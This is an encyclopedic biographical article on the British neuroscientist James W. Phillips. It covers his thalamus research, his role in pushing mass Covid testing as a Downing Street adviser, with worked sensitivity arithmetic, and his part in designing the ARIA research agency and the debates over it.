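# James W. Phillips: from neuroscience to Downing Street science adviser and AI policy writer

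## Neuroscience training and the route into government, to April 2020

James W. Phillips is a British neuroscientist who advised Prime Minister Boris Johnson on science and technology at 10 Downing Street from April 2020 to September 2022. He pressed for mass rapid testing for Covid-19 and helped set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. He has since written on the risks of advanced AI, on how far a state should be able to build and understand the technology itself, and on new kinds of laboratory. He matters to AI policy partly because he contributed to "A New National Purpose", a series of reports that the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague began issuing in February 2023. The Tony Blair Institute's later paper on new laboratories, also titled *A New National Purpose*, credits the series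 with informing the creation of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, though this is the Blair Institute's own assessment of its influence. Documents confirm Phillips's education and research, but the account of how he reached Downing Street comes largely from Phillips himself, mainly in a long Statecraft interview, *How to Build the British ARPA*.

### Oxford, Cambridge and Janelia

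Phillips took his first degree in physiological sciences at Oxford, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *The 2019 BNA Prize Winners!* (2019). He then did a joint doctorate at Cambridge and the Janelia Research Campus in Ashburn, Virginia, which belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research charity. He submitted his thesis, *Graded lines* (2019), from Magdalene College, Cambridge, in September 2018 and the corrections in June 2019. The thesis won him the association's Postgraduate Award for 2019, which the Research on Research Institute's *Invert the order! Government's role in shaping a science superpower* describes as a prize for the graduate thesis of the year.

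The thesis is about how brain regions affect one another. Phillips thought it more useful to ask what a region contributes to the activity of the others than to assign it a job in behaviour, such as choosing an action or detecting motion, as neuroscientists have usually tried to do. He judged that the evidence strongly favoured the view that regions alter one another's activity from one millisecond to the next, rather than each finishing its own calculation and then passing on the result, much as early computers worked through a problem step by step. He wrote that general principles of this kind would matter for "the study and design of intelligent systems as a whole", and noted that ideas such as attention and reinforcement learning were already influencing AI.

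In one of his two experimental projects, Phillips studied the signals that the motor cortex of mice sends to deeper structures. Neurons running to the basal ganglia, which many researchers link to selecting actions, carried information about executing movement. Neurons running to the cerebellum, better known for keeping movement smooth, carried information about preparation and reward. Existing theory had predicted the opposite. Phillips presented these findings as the start of an investigation, and his other project became his main paper.

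### The thalamus paper

The thalamus sits just above the brain stem. It relays almost all the signals that reach the cortex from the senses and lower parts of the brain, and it also carries signals between areas of the cortex. Anatomists divide it into about thirty clusters of cells, called nuclei, and have traditionally classified these by their connections, with some serving vision, some touch and some movement. This classification cannot explain why each area of the cortex receives fibres from several nuclei. Rival theories offered explanations, but each relied on a single anatomical feature, and researchers had tested them almost entirely on the senses.

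In *A repeated molecular architecture across thalamic pathways* (*Nature Neuroscience*, September 2019), Phillips, Schulmann and colleagues sorted the nuclei by gene activity instead. They injected a virus or a tracer into a chosen part of a mouse's forebrain. It travelled backwards along the nerve fibres and made the thalamic cells at the other end fluoresce. The team cut out the labelled cells one nucleus at a time, pooled them, and sequenced their RNA, which shows which genes a cell is using. The 120 samples covered 22 nuclei and eight target regions.

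The team then grouped the nuclei using the 500 genes whose activity differed most. Two nuclei stood apart, and the rest fell into three profiles, which the team named primary, secondary and tertiary. The nuclei that feed the visual cortex were spread across all three profiles, as were those for the motor cortex and those for touch, so each of these areas receives all three kinds of input. A principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which complicated data vary most, produced the same ordering. A single direction accounted for 38.3% of the variation between nuclei, and it ran from the side of the thalamus towards the midline.

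Many of the genes that varied along this axis code for ion channels and receptors, which shape how a neuron fires. Genes for fast-acting channels were more active towards the primary end, so the team expected electrical pulses to be briefer there. They recorded from three motor nuclei, one for each profile, and found the briefest pulses in the primary nucleus and the longest in the tertiary one. They also traced the full shape of 106 neurons and found that the layers of cortex a neuron reached varied with its position on the axis.

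The profiles blend into one another. When Phillips and colleagues sequenced single cells, they found many with intermediate profiles, and further staining placed most of these at the borders between nuclei. The single-cell samples under-represented the tertiary nuclei, and in one group of nuclei many cells carried both primary and tertiary markers, which does not fit a smooth progression. Existing post-mortem data from humans showed a similar separation of nuclei along the axis. Oldham and Ball (2023) later strengthened the human evidence in *A phylogenetically-conserved axis of thalamocortical connectivity in the human brain*, which combined gene data with scans that trace nerve fibres and also found a main axis running between the midline and the side. It is still debated whether to think of the thalamus as separate nuclei or as gradients. *Conserved and specialized features of thalamocortical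 wiring revealed by single-cell projection mapping*, a study of mice and marmosets, offers a way to reconcile the two views.

Phillips shares first authorship with Anton Schulmann and is credited in the list of contributions with work on "all aspects of this project". He told the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA Bulletin* (2020) that he had started the project, while the paper credits Adam Hantman, a Janelia group leader, with initiating and supervising it. The two accounts are close, since Phillips thanked Hantman in his thesis for trusting such a junior scientist to take it on. Phillips also told the *Bulletin* that the results supported the idea of a relatively "universal" algorithm in the thalamus. Pathways with similar genes and firing may well perform similar computations, but this claim goes a step beyond the data because the experiments did not measure computation.

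### From neuroscience to the ARPA model

Phillips says that during his doctorate he became interested in metascience, the study of how science is organised and funded and how to make it work better. In America he briefly knew Sydney Brenner, the Nobel Prize-winning molecular biologist. He told Statecraft that Brenner thought scientific progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order. Phillips thinks British policy mostly assumes the reverse. He said Brenner also believed that innovation should be in the hands of the young, because they are ignorant enough to try things their elders would rule out.

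The thalamus project is a fair example of the first opinion. Hantman explained in Janelia's *Now We Know How the Thalamus is Organized* (2019) that researchers had lacked good tools for studying particular subsets of thalamic neurons. The project team adapted methods from an earlier Janelia collaboration and built a public database that a single laboratory could not normally have produced.

Phillips was also talking with a network of people who studied two American institutions for lessons about research: Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the defence research agency now called DARPA. The United States created ARPA in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Kealey (2020) recounts this history in *Dominic Cummings should think again about a British ARPA*, but doubts that Britain should copy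 the agency.

Under the usual system of research grants, a scientist describes the work in advance, reviewers score the proposal and a committee picks the winners. ARPA instead let programme managers choose people and back them quickly. Phillips illustrated the difference to Statecraft with the ARPANET, the precursor to the internet. He said the agency's director, Charles Herzfeld, and a programme manager, Larry Roberts, agreed to fund it in a 20-minute conversation, for about $1 million. According to the usual histories of the network, Herzfeld had that conversation with Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office and later recruited Roberts to build it. Phillips's point about speed holds either way, but a famous success is weak evidence for a funding method without knowing how the other quick decisions turned out.

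His other argument for the model is that an agency that must justify each project by a goal already on the government's list would tend to miss opportunities nobody had foreseen. If somebody had given ARPA a mission and targets in 1957, Phillips says, nobody in Washington would have thought to list the creation of the personal computer industry, yet ARPA money helped support the researchers who pioneered desktop computing. But freedom from such goals also makes it hard for outsiders to tell, for years at a time, whether the agency is doing well.

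On 7 June 2018, while Phillips was still a doctoral student, the *Telegraph* published *Science holds the key to unlocking economic success* (Phillips and Phillips, 2018), which he wrote with a co-author listed in Janelia's catalogue as M. Phillips. They argued that the 2008 financial crisis should have led Britain to reshape its economy and that political leaders had little vision of what should come next. They thought governments should stop aiming at growth directly and try to create the future, from which growth would follow. The Research on Research Institute identifies this as the article in which Phillips and others called for the kind of agency that became ARIA.

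Phillips recalls that the computer scientist Alan Kay got in touch by commenting on an article Phillips had co-written in 2018. Kay came out of the research community that ARPA funded and went on to Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. The network collected stories from Kay and other veterans about how ARPA got things done in its early years.

The same network brought him into contact with Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum. Times Higher Education (2019) quotes Cummings calling for a civilian British version of ARPA in December 2014, more than three years before the *Telegraph* article. Cummings became Johnson's most senior adviser in July 2019, and his office invited the scientists to Downing Street's 25 September meeting about a UK agency. His slogan, "Get Brexit done, then Arpa", puzzled new colleagues, according to *Cummings*, a post by the columnist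 John Naughton on his blog Memex.

Some researchers were wary. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London, tweeted that Cummings had a "Hollywood view of scientist-as-hero", and told Times Higher Education that science leaders who welcomed him should be careful what they wished for. The physicist Richard Jones, who attended the September meeting, thought much depended on whether the new body would be a limited addition or the start of remaking the whole system. Phillips says the idea of a UK ARPA had been around for decades. His group could add several years of study and some acquaintance with people who had seen the original ARPA.

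### "Weirdos and misfits"

Cummings could bring such people into Downing Street as special advisers. Almost everyone who works in a British government department is a permanent civil servant, who must be politically impartial and stays on when the government changes. A special adviser, or "spad", is a temporary appointee, picked personally by a minister and dependent on that minister for the job. Some handle the press and others work on policy. By Phillips's count, a secretary of state, the minister in charge of a department, has between one and three, and the prime minister has about seven or eight on policy alone. He told Statecraft that special advisers can be dismissed overnight without a reason, and that they can be hired very quickly, with little formal process. The post was by far the quickest way into government for a scientist with no political past. Special advisers see essentially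 all the papers that their ministers see.

On 2 January 2020, a few weeks after Johnson won a general election, Cummings published a job advertisement of about 3,000 words on his personal blog. PoliticsHome's *Dominic Cummings calls for 'weirdos and misfits' to work for him* lists the seven categories of people he wanted: economists, project managers, junior researchers, policy specialists, communications specialists, people who could analyse data or write software, and "weirdos and misfits with odd skills". Some recruits would become special advisers and others perhaps officials. Applicants were to email a CV and a letter of at most one page. They had to commit to at least two years, though Cummings said he would "bin" within weeks anyone who did not fit.

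Euronews (2020) called the post bizarre. Dave Penman, who led the senior civil servants' union, complained that the prime minister's aides did not understand the modern civil service or how a decade of stagnant pay had affected it. The New European reported that Downing Street soon made clear that civil servants would still have to come through the normal recruitment process, so Cummings could freely fill only special adviser posts. Haddon, of the Institute for Government think tank, agreed with much of Cummings's criticism of Whitehall in *Reforming the civil service needs more than a smart Dominic Cummings blogpost*, but pointed out that building a new team in No 10 is far easier than lasting reform of the civil service.

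Phillips was one of the recruits, filling a vacancy that the post had created. When Statecraft asked whether he had approached Cummings directly, he replied that the two had already known each other a little, that the opening came up, and that "we went from that".

In mid-December 2019 the British Neuroscience Association reported that Phillips was spending a year teaching himself mathematics and theoretical neuroscience before a research post, with science policy among his outside interests. The association's spring 2020 *Bulletin* still described him as hoping for a career "at the interface of theory and experiment" and finishing a book he had begun at the start of his thesis. Accounts that date his arrival in government to 2019 therefore cannot be right.

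He started work in Downing Street, his first office job, on 15 April 2020, three days after Johnson left hospital and midway through the first Covid lockdown. He had expected to start sooner, but by his account the government's personnel systems had nearly collapsed in the emergency. He spent about ten days of the delay in his parents' garden, phoning scientists in Britain and America to ask what the official response to the virus was missing. When he arrived, he received a security briefing, a phone and a laptop.

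## Adviser in No 10: the job, Dominic Cummings and mass Covid testing, 2020 to 2022

Phillips worked in the Policy Unit, the small Downing Street team in which each adviser covers one subject for the prime minister. He covered science and technology, and told Statecraft that he thought he was the first adviser to do so. He reported to Munira Mirza, who ran the unit and reported to Johnson. He also held a new joint post as special adviser to the secretary of state responsible for science, and he worked closely with Cummings. In practice he had no fixed brief, so he looked for things that might be useful or wrong and pressed for action on them.

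*Witness Statement of Munira Mirza* (Mirza, 2023) describes the same loose arrangement but doesn't name Phillips. About half of the team were civil servants and half were special advisers. No 10 had little formal hierarchy, but everyone understood that Cummings had to be broadly happy with any new policy. From May 2020 the unit mostly went back to ordinary domestic business. A few members kept working on testing or vaccines, and Mirza sometimes raised questions for them in Johnson's meetings.

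Cummings gave Phillips access well above his rank. In *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1*, a blog post from late 2025, Phillips quotes Cummings's account of a summer 2020 meeting with security chiefs about biosecurity. Officials assured Cummings that the dangers were impossible or ten years away. Cummings then turned to Phillips, whom none of them knew, and Phillips said he had done nearly all of it himself in the laboratory in the past two or three years. The story comes only from Cummings and Phillips, who were allies, but it shows how Cummings liked to use him.

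### The testing memo

In late March 2020, Ben Warner, a data scientist in No 10, phoned Phillips and asked him to "red-team" the Covid response, or look for its weaknesses. Phillips began making calls from his parents' garden, which turned up ideas about buying vaccines, the origin of the virus and testing. The testing idea occupied him for months.

Britain was running only about 5,000 PCR tests a day that March, according to Sir John Bell, the Oxford professor of medicine, in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). PCR copies viral genetic material repeatedly, so it can detect tiny traces, but it needs a laboratory. Phillips says the rules required any other test to be at least as accurate. Officials put PCR's sensitivity at 99%, but poor swabbing and handling lowered the real figure.

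Some of the scientists he had found thought the speed and scale of testing mattered as much as its sensitivity, and in April they posted their modelling on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Phillips credits Gaurav Venkataraman, from a group called Lovelace, with the first of this work. The Research on Research Institute describes Phillips as part of the team that published the modelling, but he says he is not a named author because he was in No 10 by then. Others had the same idea, and an open letter to the government on 10 April proposed testing the whole population every week.

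Official modellers Pearson, Davies and Edmunds (2020) assumed in *A note on mass testing for COVID-19*, dated 6 April, that a rapid test would help by getting more people with symptoms to stay at home, raising the share who did so from 75% to 85% or 95%. They left out any effect on people without symptoms, whereas Phillips's network wanted to find people who didn't know they were ill. On the modellers' assumptions, a test that misses half of infections cannot deliver most of the benefit, and it may do harm if sick people go back out after a negative result.

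For three months they wrote notes without success. In mid-July, Cummings stopped Phillips in a corridor and asked how worried he was about the winter. Phillips told Statecraft that Cummings asked him to write out the argument, and that he wrote 20 pages in a Sunday afternoon, which several experts reviewed. The first version is dated 13 July, and he sent a revised one to a No 10 WhatsApp group on 19 July.

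His central point was that, for the purpose of stopping the virus, an untested infected person is the same as a false negative. Judging a test's sensitivity therefore also meant asking how many people could take it. He added that less sensitive tests most easily catch the most infectious people. His main claim, which he offered as a hypothesis for independent modellers to accept or refute, was that weekly saliva tests for everyone would eliminate Covid without social distancing. He wanted the government to start buying equipment and organising supplies at once, before the evidence was complete.

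Phillips now describes the result as the lateral flow tests people used at home, but in the memo he favoured RT-LAMP, which copies genetic material at a single temperature and needs simpler equipment than PCR. He was also open to any other test that could reach the same scale. A pilot in Southampton had been developing RT-LAMP since June, using saliva instead of swabs, according to APHA (2020), the government's animal and plant health agency.

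Cummings called the meeting. Phillips says the attendees included Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser; Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer; and directors of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. He says essentially everyone agreed with the argument, and that Imran Shafi, Johnson's private secretary for health, admitted a mistake and arranged a letter to the prime minister. Phillips, Shafi and another special adviser then briefed Johnson, and orders to pursue mass testing followed.

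Cummings gave much the same account to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). He said Phillips told him to bring in Vallance, that the young scientists presented their case, and that Vallance found it very promising and could not see why nobody had made it a priority. Cummings was Phillips's patron, so he is not a neutral witness. The WhatsApp messages are better evidence because they date from before the meeting and show Phillips proposing whom to invite.

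### What the numbers show

If 1% of a city of one million people have the virus, 10,000 are infected. A laboratory that gives a 99%-sensitive test to 10,000 people at random will test about 100 of the infected and find 99. Giving everyone a 50%-sensitive test will find 5,000. The whole advantage comes from using a hundred times as many tests; per test, the more sensitive one finds about twice as many infections.

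The comparison overstates the benefit of mass testing, because no government allocates scarce PCR tests at random. If the laboratory tests 10,000 people with symptoms and a fifth of them have Covid, it finds 1,980 of the 2,000 infected.

The cost in false alarms depends on specificity. The table assumes 99.9% for both tests.

| Strategy | Infections found | False positives | Share of positives that are real |
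|---|---|---|---|
| 99%-sensitive test, 10,000 people at random | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 99%-sensitive test, 10,000 people with symptoms | 1,980 | 8 | over 99% |
| 50%-sensitive test, all one million people | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |

If the mass test's specificity falls to 99%, it produces 9,900 false positives, and only a third of positive results are real. *Unnecessary obstacles to COVID-19 mass testing* points out that a second, confirmatory test can remove nearly all the false positives. The laboratory in the example could retest all 5,990 people who test positive when the mass test's specificity is 99.9%, but not the 14,900 who test positive when it is 99%.

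Repeating the tests makes up for some of their low sensitivity. If each round missed people by chance, two rounds would find 7,500 of the original 10,000 and three would find 8,750, and each extra round would add nearly 1,000 false positives. Real misses are less random, because lateral flow tests do not pick up samples containing little virus, as Ferguson, Dunn and colleagues (2021) found in *Validation testing to determine the sensitivity of lateral flow testing*. An infection with little virus may be just beginning, in which case a test a few days later should catch it, or it may be fading, in which case the person is probably much less infectious.

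PCR is less effective at limiting transmission when results are slow. Suppose infected people are equally infectious for five days, take a test on the first day and isolate only when they get a positive result. The average share of their infectious time spent in isolation is the test's sensitivity multiplied by the fraction of the five days left when the result arrives. This is 50% for an instant test with 50% sensitivity. For a test with 99% sensitivity, it is 79% if the result takes one day, but only 40% if it takes three. The two tests are equally effective when the slower result takes about two and a half days.

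Phillips's boldest claim, that weekly testing could replace social distancing altogether, is harder to support. *Population-scale testing can suppress the spread of infectious disease* (2021) sets out a simple model in which people stay infectious for five days on average, so a fifth of them recover each day. Testing everyone about once every ten days removes another tenth each day. Infected people then leave circulation one and a half times as fast, which is just enough to stop an epidemic in which each case infects 1.5 others. By the same arithmetic, weekly testing could stop an epidemic in which each case infects about 1.7 others if the test were perfect, or about 1.4 if it detected half of infections. Most estimates for the original virus, with people behaving normally, were between 2 and 3. Testing everybody at the same time and quarantining the contacts of those who tested positive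 would both help, and LAMP probably detected more than half of infections. Still, the case for using weekly testing to loosen restrictions was much stronger than the case for using it to replace them.

### Critics, Liverpool and Slovakia

In April 2020 the statistical paper *COVID-19: Should We Test Everyone?* warned that a low-sensitivity test would miss large numbers of infections if everyone took it, and recommended testing likely cases repeatedly instead. Phillips answered that infections are also missed when infected people aren't tested at all. That is true, but a person who tests negative may take more risks than one who hasn't been tested.

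In this rough example, the mass test wrongly clears 5,000 infected people. If everyone who tests positive isolates completely, those 5,000 would have to double their contacts to cancel the benefit. If only half of the positives isolate, a 50% increase would be enough. Whitfield and Hall (2022), in *Modelling the impact of repeat asymptomatic testing policies for staff*, similarly concluded that regular lateral flow testing cut transmission about as much as PCR, but that much depended on whether people complied.

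The open letter of 10 April gave the cost of testing the whole country weekly as about £1 billion a month. According to an official advice paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), very frequent testing would reduce the problem of low sensitivity, but the same resources might do more good if spent on making the existing Test and Trace service faster and persuading more people with symptoms to use it. Cummings had told colleagues in March 2020 that reopening the economy was worth hundreds of billions. Phillips asks why mass testing had to meet a higher standard of evidence than lockdown, which was far more disruptive. That is a fair question, though testing had to compete with other uses of the money as well as with lockdown.

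The main British trial of mass testing took place in Liverpool. From 6 November 2020, anyone without symptoms who lived or worked in the city could take a free lateral flow test, and soldiers helped to run the centres. Iain Buchan of the University of Liverpool told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he led the evaluation. In *Performance of the Innova SARS-CoV-2 antigen rapid lateral flow test in the Liverpool asymptomatic testing pilot*, García-Fiñana, Hughes and colleagues (2021) compared lateral flow and PCR results from more than 5,000 people. Both sides of the argument over mass testing could cite their findings. The rapid test detected 28 of the 70 infections that PCR found, a sensitivity of 40%, and its specificity was 99.9%. It detected ten of the 11 infections in the people with the most virus.

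*Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions* (Zhang, Barr and colleagues, 2022) compared Covid admissions in Liverpool after testing began with those in a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other areas whose earlier record resembled Liverpool's. Admissions were 43% lower in Liverpool during the first, most intensive month, and 25% lower over the whole period to 2 January 2021, with a margin of error from 11% to 35% for the second estimate. This is the best evidence that the approach worked in Britain, but it covers only one city, where infections had already been falling. Buchan also co-wrote the study.

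Phillips also cites Slovakia, which tested most of its population that autumn. Researchers credited a single round, alongside other restrictions, with cutting observed prevalence by 58%. *Technical comment on The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing* (2021) objects that they used the same tests both to intervene and to measure the effect, and assumed the tests had perfect sensitivity. With other assumptions, the projected fall over three rounds shrinks from 90% to 55%. Phillips accepts that Slovakia could not sustain the effort.

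### Why the rollout fell short

After July, Cummings ran weekly meetings on rapid testing, first without ministers and then with Johnson. In September the testing team complained that officials were still making it follow normal hiring rules. Cummings and the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service, called in the responsible officials and told them to suspend the rules. The officials didn't do so, and the two men called them back. The government went on to buy hundreds of millions of tests that autumn, and Phillips has published a photograph of a large shipment that he received on 11 October.

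Phillips thinks the main error was to give the new programme to the people who ran PCR testing. Many of them had opposed it, nobody had explained its purpose clearly, and months went by in arguments about why they were doing it. He thinks the scientists who had made the case for it should have run a separate team, with critics to check their work. He says the work progressed only when Bell supported it. He also says he once offered to pay people from his own salary because hiring rules kept them from working on Covid full-time. This experience influenced the design of ARIA.

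He also criticises the senior civil service more broadly, saying that officials who had spent their careers on tax and spending filled jobs that needed experience of crises, and that people read out scripts to the prime minister while those who had done the work sat at home. He praises many officials, especially junior ones, and says he saw little friction between the best of them and the best special advisers. He blames himself for failing to turn his network's unpaid work into a change of strategy, and says his slowness to see what school closures were doing to children is probably his biggest regret of the pandemic.

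His favourite example is the Covid pass. Officials insisted on a way to record who had taken a test, and for weeks told Johnson that it would take a long time. One of Phillips's colleagues rang the Royal Mint, and about three days later No 10 had hundreds of passes printed to banknote quality. On Friday 13 November, when Johnson again heard that a pass was a long way off, Phillips showed him one. This showed that a pass that was hard to forge could be made quickly, but it did not settle who could be turned away without one.

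Cummings left Downing Street that same day. Phillips lost the ally who had got him into the room with Vallance, but he kept his job because his formal reporting line ran through Mirza. She resigned in February 2022, and he stayed until Johnson's government ended that September. Research Professional News' *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury 'meddling'* gives the same dates for his service. After Cummings left, Phillips kept pressing his case, and at the end of December 2020 he sent the cabinet secretary a paper on biosecurity. But early in 2021 the government dropped the plan to expand test manufacturing in Britain, and Phillips does not say whether Cummings could have saved it.

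How much time the government wasted is open to dispute. Phillips says it could have changed course in April 2020, and Cummings told the Inquiry that it lost at least three or four crucial months. But the Cabinet Office told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that consistently effective lateral flow tests did not exist until summer 2020. Ministers could therefore have relaxed the PCR rule and paid for trials in the spring, but not posted those tests to every home. Cummings gave a further cause of the delay when he told MPs in May 2021 that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had focused the whole system on a public target of 100,000 tests a day by the end of April, which harmed preparations for the autumn.

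### His case against the Covid Inquiry

In its 800-page second report, published in November 2025, the Inquiry judged the government's response "too little, too late", according to HuffPost's *9 Shocking Things We Learnt From The Official Report*. It also found that Johnson and Cummings presided over a "toxic and chaotic culture" in No 10, Wootton-Cane reports in *Covid inquiry latest*.

Phillips wrote his post in response. He thinks it absurd to have lawyers alone investigate a scientific and technical failure. He complains that the Inquiry chose witnesses by job title and so missed the junior people who fixed things. To his knowledge, it asked only one of the scientists inside No 10 for a statement, and none of the women who gave Johnson his data briefings. He says Cummings made sure such people were heard, contrary to one of the report's main conclusions.

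The Inquiry's own evidence gives some support for this. Mirza describes Policy Unit staff learning informally from junior officials in December 2021 how fast the Omicron variant was spreading, then telling her so that Johnson would know. Cummings named Phillips, Venkataraman and Veronica Fowler, who worked on LAMP, in his 2023 statement, and urged the Inquiry to hear from Fowler because nobody had properly told the story of mass testing.

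But the Inquiry was examining testing separately, and Buchan gave evidence about Liverpool six months before Phillips published his post. Phillips replies that nobody can judge the decisions on lockdown without also judging the testing that might have avoided it. He admits an "obvious bias", since he belonged to the informal side of the response. Cummings listened to young scientists, but that is little evidence of how he treated everyone else.

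Phillips would rather spend the money on preparing for the next pandemic. He and Luke Stanley, a researcher for Hague, had already argued for this in the biosecurity section of a Blair-Hague report on biotechnology in early 2024. They proposed a taskforce under an outside leader who would answer directly to a senior cabinet minister. The government would publish its first costed plans within 18 months and revise them every year, and the Treasury would not be able to censor the estimates.

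## Designing ARIA and proposing a network of new laboratories, 2020 to 2026

Phillips had joined the government to improve how Britain organises science, and he returned to that work before the pandemic ended. The main result was ARIA. He told Statecraft that in 2019 Cummings set four conditions for working for Johnson, including a British ARPA and a doubling of the science budget.

The Conservatives then included the agency in their manifesto for the December 2019 election. Phillips recalls that the manifesto promised, more or less word for word, £800 million for "high-risk, high-reward" research. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) trace the idea to a government briefing of December 2019, which used the phrase "high-risk, high-payoff", and the £800 million to a research roadmap of July 2020,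 so the sum may date from later than he remembers. The promise still helped Phillips and his colleagues, who could respond to objections that the plan was risky by saying that the country had voted for risk.

### Hiring the leaders first

The planning group met twice a week in the Cabinet Room. It included Phillips, Cummings, Vallance, several officials and the head of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research. They studied the legal basis of other agencies and chose which rules to drop or add. They used the slow response to Covid as a practical test, asking whether ARIA could have quickly bought the rapid tests, gathered the right experts and run a trial.

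Phillips likes a saying of John Boyd, an American colonel who tried to reform the Pentagon in the 1970s: "People, ideas, machines — in that order!" He thinks British governments usually do the reverse, setting up a process, settling on a policy and only then looking for somebody to run it. For ARIA, the group decided to find exceptional leaders and let them choose the programmes, staff and procedures.

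Other sources support this account. In its policy statement on ARIA, the UK government left the structure below board level to the chief executive and expected the agency to make small grants quickly, without long competitions. Ilan Gur, the first chief executive, says in Asimov Press' *Inside ARIA, the UK's Bet to Build Scientific Revolutions* that the government created a "stem cell" of a funding agency and left him free to develop it. According to ARIA (2024), the first programme directors arrived in October 2023 and then picked seven areas to work in. The drawback was delay, as the Tony Blair Institute's 2025 paper on new laboratories notes that little could happen until ARIA's leaders arrived in 2022, more than two years after the manifesto.

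Most public bodies need a business case, a document that sets out in detail how they will spend their money years ahead. Phillips says ARIA's is essentially empty, and that the chair and board are responsible for the spending. The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets the secretary of state attach conditions to ARIA's grants, and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy expected these to include the Treasury's general rules for managing public money. ARIA's freedom over its spending does not come from the Act, so a later minister could tighten control without asking Parliament to change the law.

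The Act does give some protection. ARIA may give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but will probably fail, and a minister can veto the chair's choice of executives only on grounds of national security. But ARIA needs ministerial consent for what it pays its staff.

Public bodies must normally advertise contracts and hold competitions for them. When Cummings gave evidence to UK Parliament and asked for "extreme freedom", the plan was to exempt ARIA from these procurement rules and from freedom of information law. The Tony Blair Institute describes the agency as working outside the usual procurement and hiring rules. None of the Act's 14 sections mentions procurement, so the exemption has to work through the changes to other laws in the Act's schedule. According to the institute's paper, which cites Phillips's experience in No 10, the bill was also originally meant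 to replace the usual value-for-money tests with expert review. The state's auditor still examines ARIA's accounts.

Under the Act, a minister can close ARIA only after consulting the agency and winning a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Phillips overstated how easy this would be when he told Statecraft that after ten years the secretary of state can "just sign a piece of paper". The ten years run from 24 February 2022, when the Act became law, so the earliest possible closure date is February 2032. By then the first programme directors' work will be little more than eight years old. Phillips wants former DARPA directors and technologists such as Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the London AI company DeepMind, to judge the agency then. He worries that the government will instead hire management consultants, who would look for tidy processes.

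He also says the Treasury nearly stopped ARIA. In his account, summarised in the notes to *038. James Phillips and Laura Ryan*, a late 2025 episode of the Anglofuturism podcast, the Treasury tried to go back on its agreement after Cummings's recruits left. James Price, a political aide, made sure everything about ARIA went to the chancellor, Nadhim Zahawi, so that they could write the reply themselves. On Johnson's last day in office, officials advised waiting months for a business case, but Zahawi chose "the unprecedented option" of approving it at once. The story rests on Phillips's word. Parliament had passed the Act six months earlier, so the argument was presumably about money, which the Act allows but does not oblige ministers to give ARIA.

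### Objections to ARIA

Labour wanted the government to give ARIA a mission. Phillips responded with his point about ARPA and the personal computer, and added that UKRI could already pursue any goal ministers could name. When the government announced the agency, the investor Matt Clifford, who later helped lead it, was hopeful about the model but found few details. He wrote in *TiB 153* that the phrase "high-risk, high-reward research" was the closest thing to a mission statement.

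The disagreement became more concrete in 2025, when ARIA began funding experiments in solar geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate. Campaigners at the ETC Group say this goes against international moratoria. An agency that picks its own subjects can enter a field like this without any minister first making the case for it in public, a problem that Phillips's answer about missions does not address.

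Other critics complained that ARIA had no roadmap or targets by which the public could judge it. Phillips told Statecraft that the same publications also run complaints about slow, bureaucratic funders, and that the controls these critics want for ARIA may be what slows those funders down. He recalled meetings in which everyone agreed that a value-for-money rule would reduce value for money. They kept the rule so they could show a parliamentary committee that they had followed the process.

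That is a good argument against bad rules, but it doesn't give taxpayers a way to recognise a failing agency before 2032. ARIA must produce annual reports and audited accounts for Parliament, and Clifford and Gur have answered questions from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. This scrutiny can show how ARIA spent its money, but it is much less useful for judging whether the projects it funded were sensible risks.

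Phillips agrees with critics who think ARIA's budget is too small. In 2024 he expected it to reach £400 million a year by 2025, roughly the budget of a single DARPA office, although ARIA covers a wider range of subjects. He fears that in ten years nobody will know whether the idea was wrong or the agency simply funded too few programmes. If one programme in 20 produced something as important as the ARPANET, an agency that ran 20 programmes would have a 36% chance of producing nothing on that scale, even if it did everything right. With 60 programmes, the chance would fall to 5%.

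Phillips has chosen not to comment regularly on ARIA because he tells others to wait ten years before judging it, but Gur and Clifford have sometimes asked for his advice. In 2024 he thought ARIA would be safe for five years, partly because Vallance, who had sat on its board, had become Labour's science minister. Phillips saw more danger in old procedures gradually returning.

ARIA is still running in 2026, now under Kathleen Fisher. In April it announced two new focused research organisations, Echo Labs and Meridial, according to ARIA's *Insights*. These are non-profit start-ups, each set up to solve a single scientific problem in a limited time. In September a House of Lords committee pressed Fisher about ARIA's American partners. She answered that the benefits outweighed the risks, and that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher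 Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). The Act is compatible with both views, because it allows ARIA to fund work abroad but requires it to consider the benefit to the UK.

### How good is British science?

After leaving Downing Street, Phillips tried to measure how far Britain had fallen behind in science. He and Paul Nightingale, deputy director of the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, thought the world's most-cited 1% of papers was too large a group to show who leads. It contains about 18,000 papers a year, whereas in some subjects perhaps a dozen make a real difference, according to Times Higher Education's *UK science ‘smashed‘ by US and China in priority areas* (2023). Supporters of British science often point out that the country produces 13% of the papers in this group with less than 1% of the world's researchers.

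They looked instead at the 100 most-cited papers in each of three government priority fields: AI, synthetic biology and quantum computing. In the AI papers, which dated from 2020 to 2022, nearly 8% of authors were based in the UK, compared with 71% in the United States and 11% in China. In synthetic biology, nine of the 100 papers had a British co-author and 85 had an American one. In quantum computing, the whole of the UK ranked behind Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and just ahead of Switzerland.

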